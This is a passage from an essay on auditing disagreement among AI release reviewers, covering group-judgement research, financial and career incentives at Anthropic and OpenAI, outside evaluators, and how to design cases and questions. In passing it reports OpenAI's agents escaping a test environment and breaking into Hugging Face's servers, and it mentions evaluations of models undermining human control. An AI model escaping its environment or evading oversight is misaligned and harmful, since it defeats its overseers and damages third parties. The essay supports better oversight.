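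Reviewers can also share an error because they have talked to each other. The average of several people's estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates, because high and low errors partly cancel out. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that this works when the errors are independent and fall evenly on both sides of the truth. Once people have heard each other's answers, their errors are no longer independent.

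Lorenz and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise each answer over five rounds. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw none. Participants who saw other answers moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. Someone who measured the scatter only in the last round would have found close agreement that did not reflect any gain in accuracy.

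*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who learn each other's estimates usually move their own towards the most common values. If those values are wrong, the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong answer.

Other experiments found that people guess more accurately after seeing others' guesses. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six guessed proportions and could revise their guesses after seeing those of the rest of the group. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one exchange and to 9.8 after a second.

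That result does not necessarily conflict with the one from Lorenz and colleagues, because individual estimates can become more accurate while the group's average does not. Suppose the three reviewers from the earlier example, who estimated 3, 6 and 9 per cent when the true figure was 10, talk and all settle on 6. Their mean squared error falls from 22 to 16, so the typical reviewer is more accurate, but the average estimate is still 6 per cent. The company has also lost the spread of estimates that would have shown that its reviewers were unsure.

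Whether social influence improves a group's average seems to depend on how far influence is concentrated in a few people, in combination with how the group's initial estimates are spread. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, after reanalysing four datasets covering 2,885 people. Influence is highly concentrated in a release meeting that follows the safety lead's opinion. Such a meeting will do better than a simple average if the lead happens to be closer to the truth than the others and worse if not, but the people in the room usually cannot tell which is the case.

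*Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* reviews research that found people sometimes change their predictions for the worse after learning how confident others are. But it also cites work in which groups whose members learned from each other outperformed their best members working alone.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) probably provides the strongest evidence in favour of discussion. An audience of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups gave a better result than averaging thousands of individual answers. But the groups did not hear each other, so their errors stayed separate, whereas a developer that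 holds one release meeting has only one group.

Most of these experiments used questions with a definite numerical answer, and the participants had little reason to care what the answer was. Release reviewers discuss arguments as well as numbers, so discussion may help them more, because a colleague can point out a flaw in their reasoning. They also have to keep working with the people they contradict. The findings give an auditor good reason to collect each reviewer's view before discussion starts, but they do not show that reviewers should avoid discussion.

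### Evidence that nobody mentions

Discussion should help most when each person knows something the others do not. Stasser and Titus studied this situation in *Pooling of unshared information in group decision making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the facts. When every member had all the facts, most groups chose that candidate.

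In other groups, the researchers told everyone the best candidate's weaknesses but divided the strengths among the members, so the candidate looked mediocre to each of them. Together the members had every fact they needed, yet fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile because nobody can see which option is best until the members combine what they know.

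Lu and colleagues pooled 65 such studies, covering more than 3,000 groups, in *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making* (2012). Groups discussed facts everyone already had far more than facts only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

A release case could easily have this structure. Suppose three reviewers have read the same four reassuring findings. The security reviewer has also heard that an outside tester got round the safeguards in just one afternoon. The biology reviewer knows that the tests left out one type of dangerous request, and the third reviewer knows that the team monitoring the model after release is understaffed. Each of them weighs one worry against four reassuring findings and approves the model. If they had shared their worries, they might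 have rejected it.

An auditor who collected the three verdicts privately before the meeting would find unanimous approval and no noise, and so would miss the problem. An audit based on a written case would probably miss it too, because the worries are not in the file. To find it, the auditor would have to ask each reviewer what they know about the model that the file leaves out.

Hidden-profile experiments may exaggerate the difficulty, because the researchers arrange the facts so that every member starts with a misleading picture. In real reviews, the person with the crucial fact will often recognise its importance and speak up. Specialisation leaves each reviewer with more knowledge that the others lack, but it also makes it easier to know whom to ask.

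### Incentives and the trial of auditors in Gujarat

Even a reviewer who has read every test record may not want to be the person who delays a launch. Some reviewers might approve a model despite private doubts. A confidential audit could reveal those doubts if the reviewers trust the auditor to keep their answers secret. Others might talk themselves out of their doubts because the reassuring interpretation is more convenient, so they would give the auditor the same answer they gave the company.

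The best evidence on how incentives affect a whole group of reviewers comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomised trial they ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator.

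Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the going price for an audit was often less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system, which made four changes at once:

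- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat, but the visits were unannounced.
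- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared these auditors' reports across the two systems and found that the same auditors reported more accurately when the plant did not choose or pay them. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

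Many of the false readings clustered just below the legal limit, so an official who compared the auditors' reports only with each other would have seen a reassuring pattern of plants that narrowly complied. The researchers discovered the error only because somebody without the same incentive measured the same plants again.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. They did find evidence outside the randomised comparison that linking pay to accuracy had its own effect. A developer that copied only one change, such as paying outside reviewers from an industry fund, could not count on an improvement close to 80 per cent.

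There are also reasons to be cautious about applying the trial to AI. An agency can measure a chimney's emissions again within two weeks, but nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk that way. The Gujarat auditors apparently made up some of their figures, and nothing published suggests that release reviewers do this. But those auditors were outside contractors, and reviewers employed by the developer depend on it more than an auditor depends on one of several clients. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Still, it is probably true in AI as well that qualified people working under formal rules can all err in the direction that suits whoever pays them.

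Incentives may also make reviewers copy each other. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found that people with self-serving incentives conformed more and that their groups made worse decisions. In the formulas above, an incentive could therefore both add a bias and raise ρ.

### Shares and launch pressure at AI developers

Staff at the two developers with the best-documented procedures own a great deal of stock. According to Anthropic (2026), its initial public offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion. The average is about $44 million each, although early employees presumably own far more than recent recruits. A 10 per cent fall in the share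 price would cost someone with the average holding $4.4 million.

Much of this stock will become saleable in stages, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an investor's reading of the prospectus. Directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Holders can sell up to 303 million more from 15 December, up to another 303 million from 5 January, and up to 353 million more on each of 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion become saleable after the annual results, and further releases continue over the next year. The later figures probably include outside investors' shares as well as employees'. Anthropic will probably publish two or more Risk Reports while these sales are going on.

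赵's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口* reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own public offering by June 2026. In August it bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) lists two earlier sales by staff, worth $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. It also describes a sale at Anthropic earlier in 2026 in which employees sold less than investors had reportedly wanted to buy. Some employees may have kept shares because they expected a better price after the public offering.

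An employee who plans to keep company shares for ten years has a financial reason to be careful, because a disaster caused by a model would probably hurt the share price. The incentive to approve is strongest for someone who can sell soon, because a delay would lower the price now and any harm might not come to light until after the sale. Staged sales put many employees in that position at the same time. Since they would then have the same incentive, any effect on their judgement would mostly appear as shared error rather than disagreement between reviewers.

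There is less public evidence of pressure to launch. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, from August 2026, describes OpenAI pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing for expected public offerings. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and robustness of such efforts would depend partly on "market pressures". His comment is an observer's forecast, not testimony from a reviewer who felt pressured to approve something.

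The pause is evidence that commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome. Freedman argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it, which suggests that safety staff can also put pressure on the company.

Axios reports that recent departures from OpenAI include the heads of ethics and of safety systems, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. They may have left for reasons unrelated to safety. But if people who doubt a company's approach are more likely to leave, those who stay will agree with each other more. A yearly noise audit would then show noise falling, which the company could easily mistake for progress.

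### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Reviewers may also worry about their careers. This is harder to document than shareholdings, but a dispute at OpenAI has made part of it public. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

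OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential information. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed this and that they had broken "the trust essential to our work". A week later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific violations. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR.

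The researchers dispute this. In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also gave separate accounts of what the company had told them:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
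- Wang said that the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

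An outsider cannot tell which account is right. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, and employees who lose their jobs have reasons to present their conduct favourably. Both accounts could also be partly true if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly in other circumstances.

The effect on other reviewers depends more on what OpenAI's remaining staff believe than on why the company acted. The letter said that current employees had become "afraid to speak", and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. If many colleagues believe her, they may keep their objections to themselves even if OpenAI's account is accurate, whereas if they believe the company, they may simply handle documents more carefully. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect.

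None of this shows that a reviewer at either company approved a model they thought unsafe. The public accounts do not connect the three researchers to a disputed sign-off, and reviewers can judge a model correctly even when thousands of their colleagues own valuable shares. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical threshold also went against its apparent commercial interest, because it brought stricter requirements while the company was planning a public offering. Incentives therefore probably did not determine every judgement at OpenAI.

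An investigator would need more direct evidence to show that incentives had affected a particular sign-off. One example would be private estimates that reviewers recorded before a meeting and then abandoned without new information. Another would be a clear difference between the company's verdict and the verdicts of equally qualified people who read the same file and had nothing to gain from the launch. Comparing reviewers who own a lot of stock with colleagues who own little would be less convincing, because the largest holders have often been at the company longest and may differ in experience as well as wealth.

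## Designing the cases, the questions and the panel

In an appendix to *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give a procedure for organisations that want to run their own noise audit. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises it in seven steps. An AI developer could follow most of them, with some changes and a second sitting to measure occasion noise:

1. Form the audit team. It needs subject experts to write the cases, a project manager, and a sponsor who is accountable for the quality of the judgements. For a safety sign-off, a board committee would make a better sponsor than an executive who is waiting to launch.
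2. Write the cases and try them out on two or three people who will not be on the panel.
3. Write the questions.
4. Meet the sponsors. Show them the cases and the possible results, invite objections, and ask them to commit to accepting the results. They also write down how much disagreement they expect and how much they would tolerate.
5. Run the study. All reviewers work at the same time, alone, for about half a day.
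6. Give the reviewers one of the cases again several weeks later.
7. Analyse the answers and report to the sponsors.

The meeting with the sponsors matters because executives who dislike a result can easily decide afterwards that the cases were unrealistic. Their written forecasts also stop them from claiming they already knew about the disagreement.

The Uncertainty Project advises calling the exercise a "decision making study" when speaking to participants. People who know that an auditor is measuring disagreement might give the answer they expect from their colleagues. Safety staff may distrust a vaguely described test, though, so the auditor should tell them in advance who will see their answers and explain the full purpose afterwards.

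### Choosing the cases

Writing the cases is the most important step, because people won't trust results from cases that don't resemble real work. An auditor can use past releases, altered versions of them, or invented cases.

Past releases make the most realistic cases, but reviewers may recognise them even with names and dates removed. Many of Anthropic's employees see the full Risk Reports, and Anthropic publishes redacted versions, so outsiders may recognise a case too. A reviewer who remembers that the company released the model will probably approve it.

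Altered cases reduce this problem. An auditor could make one from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), whose section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The auditor could weaken the evidence for one claim and leave the other seven unchanged. The file would still read like a real one, but nobody could look up the right answer. The auditor would also have to correct every later passage that relies on the changed evidence, or reviewers might reject the case because of an editing mistake.

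Invented cases contain no company secrets, so the auditor can show them to anyone. But they tend to be too tidy, because case writers include only the facts they consider relevant, which shows reviewers where to look. Writers can use OpenAI's guidance for outside assessors as a checklist. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants each safety claim to name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A writer who leaves one of these out should do so deliberately.

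A set of eight cases could combine all three sources:

| Case | Source | Main feature of the file | Intended difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past release | Model far below every capability threshold | Clear pass |
| 2 | Altered | Testers found one weakness, and engineers fixed it | Probable pass |
| 3 | Past release | Test scores just below a threshold | Borderline |
| 4 | Invented | Strong safeguards, but too few staff to monitor the model | Borderline, repeated after six weeks |
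| 5 | Altered | A weakness came back after engineers had fixed it | Probable failure |
| 6 | Invented | Model above a threshold, with untested safeguards | Clear failure |
| 7 | Altered | A false statement hides a serious flaw | Known answer: hold |
| 8 | Invented | The summary omits a failed test | Known answer: hold |

The auditor should include both clear and borderline cases, because borderline cases alone would exaggerate the disagreement in everyday work and easy cases alone would hide it. The mixture will probably still contain a larger share of difficult cases than reviewers normally see, so the auditor should report the results for clear and borderline cases separately.

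Half a day allows about 30 minutes per case. The federal judges had less than six minutes for each offender, but they considered only seven facts. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report runs to about 60 pages, excluding its appendix. The auditor therefore has to shorten the files, perhaps to ten pages each, or ask reviewers for a second half-day. Whoever shortens a file should work from the test records, because a file based on the company's summary would repeat any error in it.

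For the second sitting, the auditor should rename the model in case 4, reorder the case's sections and place it between two new cases. Some reviewers will still recognise it and repeat their first answer, so the audit will probably underestimate occasion noise. The estimate will also be rough because it relies on only one repeated case.

It is uncertain how well answers to written cases predict real decisions, and the survey of federal judges could not settle the question. Nobody appears to have compared the two for release reviewers, but a developer could do so with little extra work. Before each release meeting, reviewers would fill in the same form they used in the audit. After several releases, the auditor could check whether the people who were strict about the written cases were also strict about the real ones. If reviewers as a group were more lenient about real releases than about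 written cases, commercial pressure would be one possible explanation, since no release depends on the answer to a written case.

### Known-answer cases

All eight cases can show whether reviewers agree. Only the two known-answer cases can also show whether reviewers agree on a wrong answer, provided the auditor's own answer is correct.

Research on medical AI shows how hard this is. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other AI systems. It cites an audit in which three academic urologists used the same guidelines to decide which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The urologists disagreed so much that the AI auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion the researchers treated as correct.

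Abou Mrad and colleagues separate questions of fact, such as whether a medical note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, from questions on which experts can reasonably differ, such as whether the note is complete enough. The flaw in a known-answer case should be a matter of fact. At least two experts from outside the panel should also confirm independently that the flaw would justify holding the model back.

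The two planted flaws should be of different kinds. AI judges of eight designs usually noticed added or altered facts in a medical note, but did little better than chance at noticing when a fact had been removed. Telling them to check for completeness did not help. They improved somewhat only when they compared the note with the original conversation fact by fact. People may do better than these judges, but omissions are probably harder for them too, because nothing on the page is wrong.

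Cases 7 and 8 could each have a flaw that a careful reader can find. In case 7, the summary could state that each hacking test ran until the model stopped making progress, while the records show that testers stopped every attempt after an hour. In case 8, the summary could leave out a test in the records in which the safeguards failed against requests in one language.

There is some evidence that experts can miss an error even with the correct information in front of them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy on breast X-rays, even though the radiologists could see the images themselves. A release case also tends to come with a recommendation, and reviewers might follow it in the same way, although they have more time than a radiologist and can argue about what they read.

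A reviewer who rejects everything would give the correct verdict on both known-answer cases without finding any flaw. The auditor should therefore count a flaw as found only if the reviewer names it. In one study of answers written for patients, AI judges and clinicians who agreed that an answer was incomplete rarely named the same omission.

Reviewers also know they are in a study, and may read more carefully than usual. A blind test would avoid this, with the auditor adding a case with a known answer to reviewers' ordinary work without telling them. This would be nearly impossible for a major release, because everyone involved knows which model the company is about to launch. It could work for smaller decisions, such as whether a new deployment needs a full review. The sponsor would have to know which case was planted, so that nobody acted on it.

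### The questions

The wording of the questions can change the answers considerably. In an audit of three commercial systems that write medical notes, researchers changed only the instructions to an AI judge, and the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. People are probably less sensitive to wording, but the auditor should still settle the wording of the questions before the first reviewer starts and not change it afterwards.

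The form should ask for both a rating and a verdict, because one does not reliably predict the other. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe AI judges that agreed with physicians when both rated the safety of medical answers on a scale. When the same judges had to choose pass or fail, they passed 89 to 100 per cent of the answers the physicians considered unsafe. Release reviewers might also give similar ratings but reach different verdicts.

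The appendix in *Noise* recommends asking for reasons only after participants have judged every case. Otherwise, a reviewer who has just written a paragraph about monitoring may look for monitoring problems in the next file. Reviewers can reopen the files when they give their reasons but cannot change their earlier answers. The form below shows how one reviewer might answer for case 4.

| Question | Example answer |
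|---|---|
| *Immediately after each case* | |
| 1. If the company releases this model as described, how likely is it that someone will get past the safeguards within 12 months and obtain the dangerous help defined on the cover sheet? (0–100%) | 15% |
| 2. How adequate are the safeguards for this release? (0 = they would stop almost nobody; 100 = no practical change would make them safer) | 65 |
| 3. Should the company release the model, release it with conditions, or hold it? | Release with conditions |
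| 4. Which conditions, if any? | Fill both monitoring vacancies first; existing customers only for a month |
| 5. Do you recognise this case? | No |
| *After the last case* | |
| 6. Which facts mattered most to your verdict, and where are they in the file? | Two vacancies in a monitoring team of five (page 8) |
| 7. What would have changed your verdict? | A successful attack in the final week of testing |
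| 8. What do you know that is relevant but not in the file? | Vacancies like these usually take months to fill |
| 9. If ten equally qualified colleagues judged this case, how many would choose the same verdict as you? | 7 |
| 10. Did you use any AI tools, and for what? | Yes, to find passages about monitoring |

The first question needs a precise event and a time limit, or reviewers will estimate the chances of different things. Developers' documents often describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. The claims in Anthropic's August report include "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Two reviewers could both accept that an event is unlikely when one means a 5 per cent chance and the other means 30 per cent.

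Question 8 is included because each reviewer may have a concern that the others have never heard. It will be most useful when the company uses the form for a real release, since nobody can have private knowledge of an invented model.

Question 9 shows whether reviewers realise how much they disagree. It can also identify reviewers who want to hold a model but expect nearly everyone else to release it. They may be the least likely to speak up in a meeting, so a developer would want to know how common they are.

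The last question covers AI tools, a newer source of shared error. If every reviewer asks the same AI model to summarise the file, they will all miss whatever the summary leaves out. Developers already use AI in this work. For example, Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. Banning AI tools would make the audit less realistic if reviewers normally use them, so it makes more sense to allow the usual tools, record who used them, and check whether those reviewers missed the same flaws.

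### Recruiting and protecting the panel

Ten reviewers from inside the company would be a reasonable target. With only two, an audit can show that they disagree but not which of them is unusual. Ten reviewers form 45 pairs for each case, but because the pairs share reviewers, they provide much less information than 45 independent comparisons would.

Some developers may have only five or six people qualified to judge a given subject. They would do better to accept a rough result than to add unqualified people, whose answers would make the company's reviewers seem to disagree more than they do. Every reviewer should judge all eight cases, so that the auditor can separate the strictness of the reviewers from the difficulty of the cases. Each reviewer should see the cases in a different random order, so that no case always follows the same one.

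Reviewers must finish before they discuss the cases, because people's answers tend to converge when they hear each other's. The simplest way to ensure this is to have everyone answer in the same session and collect the forms before anyone leaves. A discussion afterwards may uncover ambiguities in the files, but the auditor should hold it after the second sitting, or the reviewers will remember case 4 and what their colleagues said about it.

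Nobody who decides the reviewers' pay or promotion should run the audit, and an outside organisation is the better choice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides a suitable model. Several companies gave METR access to internal models and confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included only the confidential details the companies had approved. A noise audit could likewise give each developer its detailed results privately and publish a comparison. The contract should guarantee publication of the overall level of disagreement and the number of missed flaws, because a company could otherwise withhold an embarrassing result by calling it confidential.

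An outside auditor that depends on the developer for income has an incentive to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

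Reviewers' answers need protection even after the auditor removes their names, because the content can identify the writer. If a panel of ten has only one virologist, a comment about viral genetics would point to that person. Reviewers could use code numbers, and only the auditor would hold the list linking numbers to names. The auditor would destroy the list after matching each reviewer's answers from the two sittings. The developer should receive only group results and paraphrased reasons, and should promise in writing not to request individual forms or use the audit in performance reviews.

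Existing policies at Anthropic and OpenAI offer reviewers some protection. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. But these policies are for people who report a problem, and they may not cover someone who only answered "hold" eight times in a study, so the audit needs its own written guarantee against retaliation.

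Even a good guarantee may not convince every reviewer, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. The auditor could ask reviewers, on a separate anonymous sheet at the end of the form, whether they answered as freely as they would have liked. If several say no, the audit has probably underestimated the disagreement.

### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

A second panel of about ten people from outside the company would judge the same files. If the two panels reached different verdicts, the developer would know that its reviewers' agreement depended on something outsiders did not share. The comparison is useful only if the outsiders are competent and independent.

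Anthropic's published rules for choosing the people who review its Risk Reports would also suit an audit panel. Reviewers must have significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative or partner of an Anthropic employee or live with one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

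These are minimum requirements, and they do not mention previous jobs or job offers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds a similar gap in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluators work for the company while assessing it. The correct answer was "No" for an evaluator on METR's recent assessment of Anthropic who was discussing a job with Anthropic. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

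Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. An audit panel could adapt that rule by including reviewers with ties to a competitor and analysing the results with and without their answers. Excluding everyone with any connection to the industry might leave too few reviewers, because many qualified people have worked at a leading developer.

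In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower, and each of its four assessors has a separate task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the programme's terms. Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the assessors, give their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

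| Assessor | Task | Selected terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; no payment from OpenAI |
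| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's terms are the most detailed. Its staff can use at least one unreleased model, read models' unedited reasoning and see safety case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from the public report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full version.

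Mowshowitz quotes similar terms from Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics mainly object that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' tasks were very narrow and that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

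Goodfire also has financial links that an auditor would want to examine. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, though the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". The assessors can also request official statements about what they have learned informally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so some restrictions may be temporary.

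Some of these restrictions would matter less in a noise audit, because an outsider who judges an invented ten-page file does not need Slack messages or unreleased models. A bigger obstacle is that OpenAI gave the assessors different questions, which makes sense for finding flaws but does not show whether they would agree about the same evidence. An auditor would have to bring them together for half a day and give them all the same eight cases.

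Companies' fears about trade secrets could also hinder the audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work and stopping evaluators from working at two companies at once. An employee who could see an outsider's answers would compromise the audit, so any observer should check only that confidential files stay in the room. A ban on working for two companies at once would make it hard to use one outside panel for several developers, unless the panel saw only invented cases.

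### Separating the effect of the summary from the effect of the employer

If all ten insiders miss the flaw in case 8, they might have trusted the company's summary too much, or being employees might have made them less willing to find a problem. The remedies would differ, so the auditor needs a way to tell these explanations apart.

For cases 3, 5, 7 and 8, the auditor can randomly give half of each panel the test records with the company's summary and recommendation placed first. The other half get only the records. Everyone can find the planted flaws, but only half the reviewers read a reassuring account beforehand. Each reviewer gets the summary for two of these four cases, including one of the known-answer cases. For the other four cases, everyone receives the same complete file.

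With ten people on each panel, five would judge each known-answer case with the summary and five without it. The two cases together would give ten judgements in each of four groups. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Missed flaws, out of ten | With summary | Without summary |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 6 | 3 |
| Outsiders | 5 | 2 |

Reviewers with the summary missed 11 flaws out of 20, and those without it missed 5. The summary made about the same difference to insiders and outsiders. Insiders missed 9 out of 20 overall and outsiders missed 7, a gap that could easily be chance. A developer with these results should work on its summaries first. If insiders had missed most of the flaws with or without the summary and outsiders had found them, something about working at the company would be the more likely cause.

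The auditor should also compare the spread of probability estimates in each half of a panel. If estimates for case 3 lie between 5 and 8 per cent with the summary and between 3 and 30 per cent without it, much of the apparent agreement comes from the summary rather than the evidence. The auditor should calculate noise for these four cases only among reviewers who saw the same version, or the effect of the summary will look like disagreement between people.

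Random assignment makes the comparison of summaries fair, but nobody can randomly assign reviewers to employers. Insiders differ from outsiders in what they know as well as in who pays them. An insider may rightly approve case 3 because they have worked with similar models that an outsider has never seen.

Outsiders with inside knowledge could help show whether staff agree because they share information or because they share an employer. METR's team at Anthropic is the closest existing example, because its members can see much of what employees see but should own no Anthropic shares. If they judged the cases as Anthropic's staff did, shared information would be the more likely reason for the staff's agreement. If their answers were closer to those of the other outsiders, the employer would be a more likely reason. Even this group is not fully independent, since its members may want Anthropic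 to invite them back or, like the METR evaluator in job talks, hope to work there. It would also probably contain only a handful of people, so the auditor should treat its answers as a clue rather than a measurement.

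## Calculating the disagreement, with a worked example

In this invented example, four reviewers, A to D, have each rated the safeguards in five release cases from 0 to 100 without talking to one another. The company's pass mark is 70, and a rating of exactly 70 passes. The table is smaller than a real audit's so that anyone can check the steps with a calculator.

| Case | A | B | C | D | Case average |
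|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 75 | 85 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| 4 | 65 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Reviewer average | 78 | 68 | 68 | 58 | 68 |

All four reviewers pass case 1 and fail case 5. Two reviewers picked at random differ by an average of 12.3 points on the same case.

### Splitting system noise into level and pattern noise

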